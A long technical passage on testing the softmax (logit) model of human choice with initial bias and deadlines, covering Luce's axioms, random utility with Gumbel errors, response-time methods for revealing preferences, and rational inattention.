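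The ratio condition tells us how much the formula forbids. Take n options, observed at t = 0 and at m deadlines after it, and suppose that Luce's axioms hold throughout. Each rule then has n − 1 free numbers, the Luce values relative to a reference option. Those at t = 0 determine α. The other m(n − 1) numbers are weights of evidence, and the formula has to reproduce them from n − 1 payoffs and m noise levels. One of these is redundant because the unit of payoff is arbitrary, which leaves n + m − 2. The difference is

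m(n − 1) − (n + m − 2) = (n − 2)(m − 1).

This is the number of independent equalities that the softmax formula adds to Luce's axioms.

| Options | One deadline | Two deadlines | Three deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

The first column is zero for any number of options, by the earlier argument with two shoppers. The first row is zero because two options have only one payoff gap, so there is no ratio to compare. Choices between two options can still violate Preference Consistency, but the table doesn't count that condition because it is an inequality.

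Without choices at t = 0, the model is harder to test on a biased chooser. The same calculation gives (n − 2)(m − 2) equalities, so there are none to test with two deadlines, and 6 with three deadlines and eight options. If the experimenter knows the chooser is unbiased, the original count holds even without choices at t = 0.

An analyst can test all the equalities together, much as Swait and Louviere compare data sets, by fitting the choices once with separate Luce values for each deadline and once with a single u and a separate α for each deadline. With eight options and three deadlines, twice the difference in log-likelihood between the fits has approximately a chi-squared distribution with 12 degrees of freedom if softmax is right. A value above 21.0 rejects softmax at the 5% level.

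Luce's axioms impose many more restrictions on choice than the formula adds to them. Eight options form 28 pairs, and seven Luce values must account for all 28 log-odds, so each rule must satisfy 21 equalities. That makes 84 across t = 0 and the three deadlines, before counting restrictions on menus of more than two options. The formula adds 12 equalities, and only these bear on whether there is one u to interpret, because choosers could satisfy the other 84 with a different u at every deadline.

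Luce's axioms also determine the curve, and the objection still has some force on this point. Suppose an unbiased person takes a over b 73.1% of the time and b over c equally often. Luce's axioms then require 88.1% for a over c, while a probit with equal utility gaps requires 89.1%. To make this difference twice as large as its standard error, an experimenter would have to observe the choice between a and c about 4,000 times, even if the other two frequencies were known exactly. Researchers therefore often choose between these curves by convention. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter recommend looking for conclusions that hold for every curve on which stronger preferences produce higher frequencies. Consistency is one such conclusion for unbiased choosers.

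### QR codes and a constant mix of evidence

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues defend Consistency with the version of the QR code experiment in which a subject earns money for either the black or the white squares of a single code. They argue that if two such codes both have a black majority, subjects will pick black more often for the code with more black squares under any time limit, because they sample from the true proportion of black squares, which does not change while they look.

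We can check this for a simple subject who samples an odd number of squares at random, with replacement, and picks the colour that appears more often. Suppose the first code has 248 black squares out of 441 and the second has 229. Choosing black instead of white is worth 55 dollars more with the first code and 17 dollars more with the second, a ratio of 3.24.

| Squares sampled | Picks black, 248 code | Picks black, 229 code | Ratio of log-odds |
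|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.3% | 52.9% | 3.25 |
| 9 | 65.0% | 54.7% | 3.27 |
| 101 | 89.6% | 65.1% | 3.46 |

The order is the same in every row, as Consistency requires. Softmax requires the ratio of log-odds to be constant. The ratio stays close to 3.24 while the subject samples few squares, but it gradually rises as the sample grows. Strictly speaking, softmax therefore forbids this subject's pattern of choice. An experimenter would need a very large data set to detect the violation, so the formula is a good approximation here.

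The QR code suits the model because every square provides the same kind of evidence, so looking longer adds evidence without changing what it favours. If shoppers read one attribute after another, what the evidence favours can change as they look.

Suppose a shopper chooses between a cheap yoghurt from a known brand and an expensive one with better ingredients. With the packages hidden, she picks each half the time. After two seconds she has seen the brand and the price, and she takes the cheap yoghurt 70% of the time. After twenty seconds she has read the ingredients and takes it 35% of the time. The weight of evidence for the cheap yoghurt is 0.85 at two seconds and −0.62 at twenty. This breaks Preference Consistency, because u would have to be higher for the cheap yoghurt than for the expensive one at two seconds and lower at twenty.

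Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Huseynov and Palma from 2021, as evidence that the importance of attributes depends on the time available. They reconcile this with softmax by putting brand and price into the initial bias. If the analyst counts the shopper's choice from the front of the package as t = 0, she chooses the cheap yoghurt 70% of the time at first, and this falls to 35% as she gets more time. Softmax can explain the fall as a preference for the expensive yoghurt overcoming an initial bias toward the cheap one.

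Changing the baseline is reasonable if people take in brand and price at a glance. But the two-second choices now determine α, which leaves only one deadline, and the model could fit any choices made at it. To test the new baseline, the experimenter has to add a third deadline and at least one more yoghurt. If the shopper reads the ingredients before the second deadline and the place of origin before the third, the ratios between weights will change again unless both attributes separate the yoghurts in the same proportions.

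The formula therefore allows both price and ingredients to contribute to u, but only if each further second adds evidence from them in the same proportions. Other models drop this restriction. One, by Sullivan and Huettel (2021), estimates a separate rate of evidence for each of two attributes at each moment. Unlike softmax, it can describe a person whose evidence changes direction halfway through a decision.

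### Experiments with time limits

*Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (Ortega and Stocker, 2016) fitted a formula equivalent to softmax to choices made under several time limits. The 30 subjects, recruited online, solved puzzles made of six patches of black and white circles arranged in a ring. A subject set the colours of three circles in the centre so that each patch matched at least one of them in colour and position. Only one of the eight possible answers was right.

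Subjects practised four of the five puzzles in 90 trials of ten seconds each, then did 285 test trials lasting 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. A cue appeared one second before the end of each test trial, but subjects did not know in advance how long a trial would last, so they could not plan for a short one. This supports the assumption that the initial bias is the same at every deadline. The fifth puzzle, which was the most common practice puzzle with its colours reversed, appeared only in the test, once in every 19 trials.

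For each subject, Ortega and Stocker estimated a payoff for each answer to each puzzle, a noise level for each duration, and a prior probability for each answer, shared across puzzles. The logarithm of the prior plays the role of α. Without the prior, the model is a multinomial logit. They measured misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed frequencies agree. It averaged 0.035 bits with the prior and 0.050 bits without it. Noise was lower at longer durations, and its inverse rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. On the practised puzzles, the right answer had the highest payoff.

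The result supports the bias term and shows that payoffs that do not vary with time can describe the choices fairly well, but it is a weaker test of the axioms than the fit suggests. Subjects always chose from all eight answers, so the experiment could not test the Choice Axiom, which compares menus of different sizes. Ortega and Stocker estimated the prior by averaging the same test choices over puzzles and durations, not from choices at t = 0. They compared the two formulas with each other, but not with a model in which payoffs change with duration, which testing the 12 equalities for eight answers and three durations would require. The data are also sparse, with 120 frequencies for each subject (five puzzles, three durations and eight answers) estimated from 285 trials. Ortega and Stocker added one to every count, which pulls the observed frequencies towards an even split.

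On the reversed puzzle, the fitted payoffs were nearly flat and varied from subject to subject, although solving it counted for as much as solving any other puzzle. The subjects had not learned the answer, so u here reflects what they could work out in the time, and its flatness is not evidence that they cared less about this puzzle.

Food choices come closer to preference. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, had people make real choices between two foods under high and low time pressure, and compared four versions of the drift diffusion model, an evidence accumulation model. A seven-parameter version accurately accounted for both the choices and the response times in both conditions. Time pressure changed two of its parameters: the height of the barrier (the evidence threshold) and the noise in the slope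 (the rate at which evidence builds up).

Softmax predicts a change in the barrier. In the simplest drift diffusion model, the barrier height corresponds to 1/λ. For their simulated snack choices, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive barriers of 0.849 for a four-second limit and 1.442 for a twelve-second limit, so the noise λ falls from 1.18 to 0.69.

The change in the slope is harder to reconcile with the formula. Suppose the slope varies from one occasion to the next, so that the gap between b and c is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the gap between a and c is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The average gaps are then 1 and 2. The log-odds for a over c are 2.1 times those for b over c with a barrier of 1, and 2.6 times with a barrier of 2, so the ratio condition fails even though the average payoffs stay the same. If time pressure also alters how much the slope varies, the ratio can move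 further. The size of the variation determines whether the effect is large enough to matter for real food choices.

Reutskaja and colleagues explained the results of their 2011 food experiment with models in which people look at items at random and then take the best one they have seen, with some noise. Without the noise, a person who has time to see only two of three snacks takes the best one two thirds of the time and the second best one third of the time. The same person always takes the best when offered only the best and the second best. The odds of choosing one over the other therefore depend on the menu, so this person violates the Choice Axiom even without noise.

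Neither the puzzle experiment nor the experiment by Milosavljevic and colleagues tests the full set of axioms. The food choices were all between pairs, so they provide no evidence about larger menus. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues analyse no outside data in their article, and in 2022 they described experimental tests of their decision algorithm as still in progress.

A full test needs choices at t = 0 and at least two later deadlines, from both pairs and larger menus. It also needs many repetitions, even in the smallest case of three options and two deadlines, where there is only one equality to check. For the chooser in the running example, observed at t = 0 and at noise levels of 2 and 1, the equality requires b to lie halfway between c and a at both deadlines. Suppose that for another person b moves from halfway to a quarter of the way. For that difference to be twice its standard error,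 the person must choose about 530 times between b and c, and as often between a and c, in each of the three conditions. This adds up to about 3,200 choices, enough for habit to change the bias during the experiment. Pooling many people reduces the number of choices each must make, but people with different payoffs can each satisfy the equality while their pooled frequencies violate it.

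## Random utility and other reasons why choices vary

Even when a person's choices pass every test of the softmax formula, they vary from one occasion to the next, and what u measures depends on why they vary. In a random utility model, each option's value is partly random on each occasion, and the person chooses the option with the highest value. The random part may be a mistake in judging the options or a real change in taste. In other models, the values are not random, and people deliberately randomize their choices or accept some mistakes because avoiding them takes effort.

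### From random values to the formula

The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that a person comparing two stimuli has a fluctuating impression of each and picks the stronger impression. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues write softmax in the same way. At deliberation time t, option a has the value

u(a) + λ(t)ε(a), where ε(a) = α(a) + X(a).

The errors X are independent and all follow the Gumbel distribution, in which X is at most x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Its density is bell-shaped with a long right tail. Its mean, 0.577, is the same for every option and so doesn't affect choice. Its standard deviation is 1.28.

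Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof that these values produce the softmax formula, a result he credits to Holman and Marley. With initial bias included, the steps are:

1. Divide every value by λ(t). This doesn't change which value is highest, so the chooser takes the option with the highest u/λ(t) + α + X. Write s(a) for the softmax weight, exp(u(a)/λ(t) + α(a)).
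2. Replace X(a) with −ln Y(a), where Y(a) is a random waiting time that exceeds y with probability e^(−y). This gives the Gumbel distribution, because X(a) is at most x exactly when Y(a) is at least e^(−x).
3. Raise e to the power of each value from step 1. The result for option a is s(a)/Y(a), which is highest for the option with the lowest Y(a)/s(a).
4. Y(a)/s(a) is also a waiting time, and it exceeds y with probability e^(−s(a)y). It is as if every option had an alarm clock and the chooser took the option whose clock rang first.
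5. The probability density of a's clock ringing at y is s(a)e^(−s(a)y). Each other clock is still silent at y with probability e^(−s(b)y). Multiplying all of these gives s(a)e^(−Sy), where S is the total weight of the menu.
6. Integrate over y from zero to infinity. The result is s(a)/S, the softmax formula.

In the running example at λ = 1, a's clock therefore rings first 56% of the time.

In this version of the model, the initial bias is a systematic error of size λ(t)α in valuing an option. At λ = 2 the chooser overvalues c by 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, relative to a and b, so c, with a payoff of 0, is chosen slightly more often than a, with a payoff of 2. At λ = 0.5 the overvaluation is only about 0.55.

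### How far Luce's axiom forces the Gumbel distribution

The Gumbel distribution looks like a strange choice for errors, and Thurstone used the normal distribution. Yellott asked whether any other error distribution would always lead to choices that satisfy Luce's axiom. He assumed, as in Thurstone's simplest model, that the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option.

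If people choose only between pairs, error distributions other than the Gumbel can also satisfy Luce's axiom. Only the difference between the two errors matters, and the axiom requires this difference to have a logistic distribution. The difference between two Gumbel errors is logistic, but so is the difference between two errors from the Gumbel's mirror image, which has a long left tail. Yellott describes a third distribution, from work by R. G. Laha, with a formula that fills at least a page.

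Menus of three options separate these distributions. For a chooser without bias, with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the choice probabilities are:

| Errors | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Mirror image of Gumbel | 70.2% | 24.5% | 5.3% |

Gumbel errors and their mirror image both make the odds for b over c 2.7 to 1 when only those two options are available. With the mirror image, adding option a raises these odds to 4.6 to 1, which violates Luce's choice axiom. Yellott proved that only Gumbel errors satisfy the axiom for pairs and triples whatever the payoffs are. Daniel McFadden had independently proved a similar result in 1974 with an extra assumption about the errors.

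Choice data do not usually identify the error distribution this precisely. *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (Yellott, 1978) constructs infinitely many pairs of different error distributions, none of them Gumbel, that no experiment with three options can tell apart. The proof that the errors must be Gumbel also assumes that they are independent. Hunger, for example, might add the same random amount to the value of every food on a menu. The errors would then be correlated, but choice data could not reveal this because the same food would still rank highest. Econometricians use correlated errors in models such as the nested and mixed logit.

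Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker assumption than Luce's. Someone chooses from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. The host then offers k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk, and the guest still takes one drink. It seems reasonable that the probability of having coffee should stay the same. In a random utility model, what matters is now the best of the k cups of each kind. The highest of k Gumbel errors is at most x with probability

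exp(−e^(−x))^k = exp(−e^(−(x − ln k))),

which is the same distribution shifted up by ln k. The shift is the same for all three drinks, so it cancels. No other distribution has this property for every k. If the errors had an upper limit, for example, then with enough cups the guest would almost always end up with the drink that has the highest payoff.

The assumption is questionable because it treats the chooser as making an independent error about each identical cup, when someone who misjudges coffee today probably misjudges every cup in the same way.

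Choosing the worst option causes another difficulty. In 1959 Luce proved that no model of Thurstone's kind can satisfy the axiom both when people pick the best option and when they pick the worst, except when all options are equally likely. In the example with Gumbel errors, a chooser who names the option with the lowest payoff plus error names c 70.2% of the time, b 24.5% and a 5.3%. The axiom would require 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Yellott points out that the axiom holds in both tasks if the chooser reverses the sign of the payoffs, but not of the errors, when picking the worst. But then an error that makes c look better would make the chooser more likely to name c as the worst, which makes no sense if it is an error about c's value.

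### When people misjudge fixed values

Suppose each option has a fixed value to the person and the random part is a mistake in judging that value. Then u is the true value, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues intend, and the standard deviation of the mistakes is proportional to λ(t).

On this account, choice frequencies can measure strength of preference because the errors are the same size for every pair. If some pairs were easier to judge than others, the frequencies would depend on both the payoff gap and the difficulty of the judgement.

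### When tastes vary

Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes but people want different things. A firm lets 100 employees choose between a blue pen and a black one, and between a posting in Lisbon and one in Oslo. Sixty take the blue pen and sixty choose Lisbon. Every employee would pay 10 cents to get their preferred pen and 10,000 euros to get their preferred posting.

The log-odds are 0.41 in both cases, so a logit model with the same noise for both choices gives Lisbon the same payoff advantage over Oslo as the blue pen has over the black one. But the average employee values the blue pen 2 cents more than the black one, and Lisbon 2,000 euros more than Oslo. The frequencies count each employee's choice equally, however strong the preference. They depend on the average gap in value relative to the spread of tastes, and this ratio is the same for pens and postings.

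The same applies to one person whose taste changes between occasions. If the soup eater who follows the weather minded having the wrong lunch a hundred times as much, they would still order soup just as often.

Deadlines help distinguish varying tastes from mistakes, because mistakes should become rarer with more time. Employees who have a month to think about Lisbon and Oslo will still split, because their tastes differ. Unless the split is the same as at t = 0, softmax can fit it only if λ(t) levels off above zero. The remaining noise would then reflect disagreement among employees, and the payoff would describe an average employee.

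### When people randomise on purpose or save effort

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a person who chooses the probabilities themselves. From a menu, the person picks the probabilities p(a) that maximise

Σ p(a)u(a) − Σ c(p(a)),

where both sums run over the options in the menu and c is a cost that depends only on the probability. The first sum is the expected payoff. If c is zero, the person always takes the option with the highest payoff. A suitably curved c makes it worthwhile to give every option some probability.

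The cost c(q) = λq ln q leads to the multinomial logit. As p(a) rises, expected utility changes at the rate u(a) and the cost changes at the rate λ(ln p(a) + 1). Because the probabilities must add up to one, the person can only move probability from one option to another, and at the best mixture no such move helps. So u(a) − λ ln p(a) must be the same for all options, which makes p(a) proportional to exp(u(a)/λ).

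This model produces the same choices as random utility with Gumbel errors, but u is only part of the person's objective. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 and λ = 1, the mixture that maximizes the whole objective has an expected payoff of 1.58, below the maximum of 2. The meaning of the rest of the objective depends on why the person mixes.

Fudenberg and colleagues give two reasons why a person's choices might vary. First, the person may like to mix, perhaps as protection against being wrong about their own utility. The mixture is then worth its average payoff of 1.58 plus 0.83 for the mixing, or 2.41, so a friend who handed over option a, worth 2, would make the person worse off. Second, deciding carefully may take effort. If picking at random takes no effort, this mixture takes 0.27 in effort and is worth 1.31, so the friend would make the person better off. The choice frequencies are the same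 in both cases. People also weigh payoff against effort in models of rational inattention, where the effort goes into getting information.

The size of a preference inferred from choice probabilities depends on the cost function. With a logarithmic cost like the one above, the payoff gap is λ times the log-odds, so the gap for an 88% choice is twice the gap for a 73% choice. Some economists have used a quadratic cost, c(q) = ηq² with η positive, which makes the payoff gap proportional to the difference between the two probabilities. The gap for the 88% choice is then 1.65 times the gap for the 73% choice. Both costs rank the two preferences the same way.

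The ranking also holds when Luce's axiom fails. Fudenberg and colleagues show that their model holds for some cost function exactly when the choice probabilities satisfy a weaker version of the axiom, which requires constant ratios across menus for an increasing function of the probabilities instead of for the probabilities themselves. They assume that the data include all pairs and triples of options and that every option has positive probability. Whatever the cost function, the option that a person chooses more often from a menu has the higher u.

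Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, study people whose reason for mixing breaks this link. These people have preferences over lotteries and see choosing at random as a way to create a new lottery. In a simplified example, someone is unsure which of two tastes is really theirs and judges every plan by the taste under which it does worse.

| Plan | Value under first taste | Value under second taste | Worse of the two |
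|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Play | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Film | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between concert and play | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When all three events are available, this person tosses a coin to choose between the concert and the play, and never goes to the film. If the play is sold out, a coin toss no longer protects them, so they always go to the film. They therefore choose the concert more often than the film when all three are available, even though they prefer the film to the concert.

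The example violates a condition called Regularity, which requires that removing an option never lowers the probability of another. Every random utility model, including softmax, satisfies Regularity, because the option with the highest value in a menu still has the highest value after another is removed. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues prove that their model must violate Regularity somewhere unless people are indifferent between the options they mix. An experimenter can therefore distinguish this kind of hedging from softmax by removing options.

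There is good evidence that some people randomise deliberately. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues point out that in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment on repeated lottery choices, subjects knew when they were answering the same question three times in a row, and most later reported choosing different answers on purpose. Their tastes are unlikely to have changed within seconds. Dwenger and colleagues studied applicants to German universities who had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, knowing that one would be chosen at random to count. A significant fraction submitted inconsistent rankings even when they had no strategic reason to do so. In an experiment by Kircher and colleagues, subjects could take 7.50 euros and leave another person nothing, have both people get 5 euros, or choose a lottery between the two. About a third chose the lottery.

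These experiments show that mixing is common, but they don't show how much of the variation in everyday choices comes from it. For the subjects who did mix, a 60% frequency is deliberate, so an analyst can't treat the other 40% as errors.

### Choices alone do not reveal the ranking

The accounts so far concern how to read the size of u. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) point out that in a random utility model, we can't even tell from choice frequencies which of two options has the higher utility unless we make assumptions about the noise. They note that specialists know this result well but rarely state it.

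Suppose a is better than b by 1. On each occasion, noise with an average of zero is added to this difference. The noise is −2 with probability 0.6 and +3 with probability 0.4.

| Noise | Probability | Difference the chooser perceives | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.6 | −1 | b |
| +3 | 0.4 | +4 | a |

The average perceived difference is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = 1, which equals the true difference, but the person chooses a only 40% of the time. An analyst who fits a logit model without bias therefore concludes that b is better.

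Choice frequencies depend on how often the perceived difference is positive, not on how large it is. Either option can therefore have the higher average utility, for any frequencies strictly between 0 and 100%, if the differences in its favor are large enough. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues require noise without gaps between its possible values, and spreading a little probability between −2 and +3 would satisfy this while hardly changing the numbers.

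If the noise reflects varying tastes, the table describes 60 people who slightly prefer b and 40 who strongly prefer a. The majority then prefers b, but the average preference favors a, and u represents the average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that lopsided noise arises naturally when a person's attitude to risk varies.

Choices made at one deadline can pass the tests of the softmax formula even with such noise, because Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow the shape of the noise to differ from pair to pair. The formula excludes such noise by assumption. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors is symmetric, so once the bias is removed, the option with the higher payoff is chosen more than half the time.

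Comparing deadlines requires a weaker assumption, that more time shrinks the noise but leaves its shape unchanged. The perceived difference is then 1 + λn, where λ is the scale of the noise and n is −2 or +3 with the same probabilities as before. At t = 0 only the sign of n matters, and the person takes a 40% of the time. The share stays at 40% until λ falls below 0.5, when 1 − 2λ becomes positive and the person always takes a. In general, shrinking noise of a fixed shape can never lower the share of the option with the higher payoff. An increase in an option's share from its level at t = 0 therefore reveals a preference for that option, whether or not the noise is symmetric. The comparison doesn't help if the noise is varying taste, which time doesn't shrink, or if the shape of the noise changes with the deadline.

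### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues instead solve the problem by recording how long people take when they can answer whenever they like. They assume that a person decides faster when the perceived difference is larger, whichever option it favours, but they don't need to know how much faster.

Under this assumption, choosing a within τ seconds means that the perceived difference was at least some size d. Choosing b within τ seconds means that it was at least d in b's favour. Let F_a(τ) be the fraction of choices of a that take at most τ seconds, and define F_b(τ) in the same way for b. If

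p(a,b) × F_a(τ) ≥ p(b,a) × F_b(τ) for every τ,

then differences of at least d in a's favour are at least as common as differences of at least d in b's favour, for every d. The average difference therefore can't favour b, and u(a) ≥ u(b). The noise can have any shape.

Suppose a person chooses a in 60 of 100 trials and b in the other 40, and 18 of the choices of a (30%) take less than a second. The condition requires that, at every moment, the running count of choices of a be at least as high as that of b. So up to 18 of the choices of b (45%) can also take less than a second, which means that choices of b can be somewhat faster than choices of a.

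In the case where a is better by 1 but is chosen only 40% of the time, the choices of a are the fast ones because they come from a difference of 4. These fast choices mean that b doesn't satisfy the condition. But a doesn't satisfy it either, because with no limit on τ the condition requires a share of at least half. The condition therefore avoids the wrong conclusion that b is better, but it doesn't establish that a is better.

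With symmetric noise, the condition always holds for the better option, so an analyst who believes that choices follow a logit without bias loses nothing by using it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that data from standard drift diffusion models also satisfy the condition.

#### Predicting choices between new pairs

Assuming symmetric noise also lets an analyst predict choices between options that the person has never compared. Suppose the person chooses crisps over a reference snack with probability p, which is above one half. Because the noise is symmetric, the perceived difference exceeds its average in half of the trials. These trials produce the fastest choices of crisps, and they are a fraction 1/(2p) of all crisps choices. The response time at that percentile corresponds to the average difference, and a shorter time means a larger payoff gap between crisps and the reference snack.

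Suppose people take crisps over the reference 80% of the time and nuts over the reference 70% of the time. The method then compares the 62.5th percentile of response times for crisps with the 71.4th percentile for nuts. If these are 2 seconds and 1.5 seconds, the method ranks nuts above crisps, although crisps beat the reference more often. Softmax without bias would rank crisps above nuts. They disagree because softmax assumes that all comparisons are equally noisy, and here the comparison with nuts would have to be noisier.

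The published article, *Time Will Tell* (2021), applied the method to real choices. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* that it correctly predicted 81% of the choices between snacks that were not used to infer preferences. They then tried it on two existing data sets of repeated choices between risky options. It correctly predicted 76% and 72% of new choices, compared with at most 60% and 59% for standard models that assume particular formulas for utility and noise.

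This is substantial evidence that response times carry information about preferences. It is weaker evidence against logit noise, because the standard models restrict the utility function as well as the noise, and either restriction could cause their errors. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani predicted choice frequencies, they also assumed that the noise has the same shape for every pair, as it does in the logit, and the method lost its advantage.

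#### When speed misleads

Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, review evidence from many laboratory experiments, and increasingly from the field, that closer decisions take longer. Journal editors, for example, take longer over papers whose quality makes the decision closer. They warn that speed can also reflect how simple a choice is, or whether a person answers by instinct. Comparing the pens with the postings by response times would therefore be risky, since people may take weeks over a posting because it is complicated.

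The same worry applies to initial bias. The chooser in the running example might pick the familiar brand c quickly out of habit, and the method would then wrongly imply a large difference in value. Benkert and colleagues address a similar problem in choices influenced by defaults. They assume that two opposite defaults distort an indifferent person's choice equally, and use response times to estimate how many people truly prefer each option. In an experiment that included a neutral version with no push toward either option, their estimate came very close to the share who chose each option in that version.

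Response times could also correct a simple count of how many people choose each option. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025), in *Who Likes It More?*, use them in large surveys to find which option a group prefers and to rank populations by strength of preference.

None of these methods uses choices made under the fixed deadlines of a softmax process. An experimenter who wants both kinds of evidence has to collect the choices twice, once with the deadlines and once without.

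### Rankings from larger menus

Charles Manski found in 1975 that, under a fairly weak assumption about the errors, choice frequencies from a menu of any size reveal the ranking of payoffs. Later work weakened the assumption to exchangeability, which means that swapping the errors of any two options leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the errors are exchangeable and people choose the option with the highest payoff plus error, they choose a more often than b exactly when u(a) > u(b). The errors need not be Gumbel or even independent. The noise of −2 and +3 can't come from exchangeable errors, because the difference between two exchangeable errors is always symmetric around zero.

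Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, examines how much of this result still holds if people overlook some options or if the errors aren't exchangeable. With two options, a different cutoff can replace one half. Suppose a shopper always notices b but notices a only half the time. Even if she takes a 73% of the time when she sees both, she takes it 37% of the time overall. An analyst who knows how often she notices a can still infer the ranking by using a cutoff of 25%.

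With three options, a single cutoff may not exist. Suppose the shopper always notices a and c but notices b only half the time, and that her errors are unbiased and Gumbel-distributed. If a and b have equal payoffs, she takes a three times as often as b when c is so bad that she never takes it, but only about twice as often when c is much better than both. An analyst who sees her take a 2.5 times as often as b can't tell from this ratio whether a or b is better.

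Komarova shows that simple cutoffs work again, for every exchangeable error distribution, when the probabilities of noticing each set of options satisfy certain balance conditions. These conditions hold, for example, if a shopper is equally likely to consider any two sets of the same size. They become more restrictive as the number of options grows. When the conditions fail, opposite rankings can produce the same choice probabilities.

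Komarova finds that when people notice every option but their errors are not exchangeable, in general no rule for inferring the ranking from the choice probabilities works for all error distributions. If the analyst knows the distribution, however, the probabilities can determine the ranking.

Softmax with initial bias belongs to this last case. Options with different biases have errors with different averages, so the errors aren't exchangeable. The analyst can still recover the ranking because the errors have a known shape (Gumbel) and choices at t = 0 show how far the bias shifts each option's errors.

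## Two decision processes that lead to the formula

A random utility model produces the softmax formula if people's errors follow the Gumbel distribution, but it doesn't explain why they would. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive almost the same formula from a model of a person who decides how much to find out before choosing. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive it from a model of a person who compares options two at a time until a deadline. In both models, the payoff u describes something about the chooser besides the choice frequencies, which is a reason to treat u as more than a coefficient.

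### Paying for information

The economist Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention describes people who don't know what their options are worth but can find out at a cost. They start with beliefs about the possible payoffs, which economists call a prior. They then decide what to learn, with no limit on the kind of question they can ask, and take the option that looks best given what they learned.

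The theory bases the cost of the answers on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible states of the world have probabilities P_k, the entropy is −Σ P_k ln P_k. It is zero for someone who is certain and 0.69 for someone who thinks two states are equally likely. The information a person acquires is the average fall in entropy, called mutual information. Matějka and McKay point out that the cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions a person would have to ask.

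Suppose a shopper knows that one of two yoghurts is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Each unit of information she acquires lowers her payoff by λ = 1. The table shows what she gets from learning different amounts.

| Chance of taking the better yoghurt | Information acquired | Expected payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
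| 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.31 |

She does best at 73%, which is the multinomial logit probability for a payoff gap of 1 and noise of 1.

To find the general rule, Matějka and McKay first show that each option needs only one signal. Someone who receives two different signals and takes the same option after both has paid for a distinction that makes no difference. The information acquired is therefore the mutual information between the state and the choice:

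I = E[ Σ_a p(a,A) ln(p(a,A)/P0(a)) ].

Here p(a,A) is the probability of choosing a from menu A in a given state, E averages over states using the prior, and P0(a) is the average of p(a,A) over states. The person picks the probabilities in every state to maximise

E[ Σ_a p(a,A) u(a) ] − λI.

As with deliberate mixing, no shift of probability between options can help at the optimum, so u(a) − λ ln(p(a,A)/P0(a)) must be the same for every option the person ever takes. (Changing p(a,A) also changes P0(a), but that effect cancels.) Solving for the probability gives

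p(a,A) = P0(a) exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ_b P0(b) exp(u(b)/λ).

This is the softmax formula with ln P0(a) in place of the initial bias α(a). If the options look the same beforehand, so that swapping their names would leave the person's beliefs unchanged, then P0 is equal for all options and the formula becomes the multinomial logit, whatever the prior is otherwise.

On this account a person looks more closely when more is at stake, because multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing the cost of information by ten. Choice frequencies therefore track strength of preference, which helps with the objection about the person who samples four squares of a QR code whatever the prize. If that person instead pays 100 euros per unit of information and can't tell beforehand which code carries the larger prize, they take the better code 53% of the time when the gap is 13 euros and more than 99.9%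 of the time when it is 758 euros.

### The weights are part of the solution

The average probabilities P0 are not given in advance. Matějka and McKay show that they maximise

E[ λ ln Σ_a P0(a) exp(u(a)/λ) ],

which depends on the prior, the menu and λ. The softmax process, by contrast, needs an α that stays the same at every deadline. Nor is P0 the same thing as p_0, the rule for choosing with no time to look. When information is infinitely expensive, a rationally inattentive person simply takes the option with the highest expected payoff under the prior, every time.

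One of Matějka and McKay's examples has a safe option worth ½ and a risky one worth 0 in a bad state and 1 in a good state. If the states are equally likely, P0 is ½ for both options whatever λ is, and the choices are those of an unbiased softmax process. If the bad state has probability 0.6, the weight on the risky option depends on λ:

| Cost of information λ | Takes risky option, average | In the good state | In the bad state |
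|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 9% | 14% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 81% | 7% |
| near 0 | 40% | 100% | 0% |

In the bad state the risky option is worth nothing, yet the person takes it more often as λ falls from 1 to 0.5, 13% of the time instead of 6%. When information is easier to get, the risky option becomes worth considering, and the person also takes it by mistake more often. An analyst who subtracts the log-odds at the shorter deadline from those at the longer one would conclude that this person prefers an option worth 0 to one worth ½. As λ falls further, the share falls again, and the same calculation gives the opposite answer. Using choices at t = 0 doesn't fix the method, because with no information the person never takes the risky option and the log-odds are undefined.

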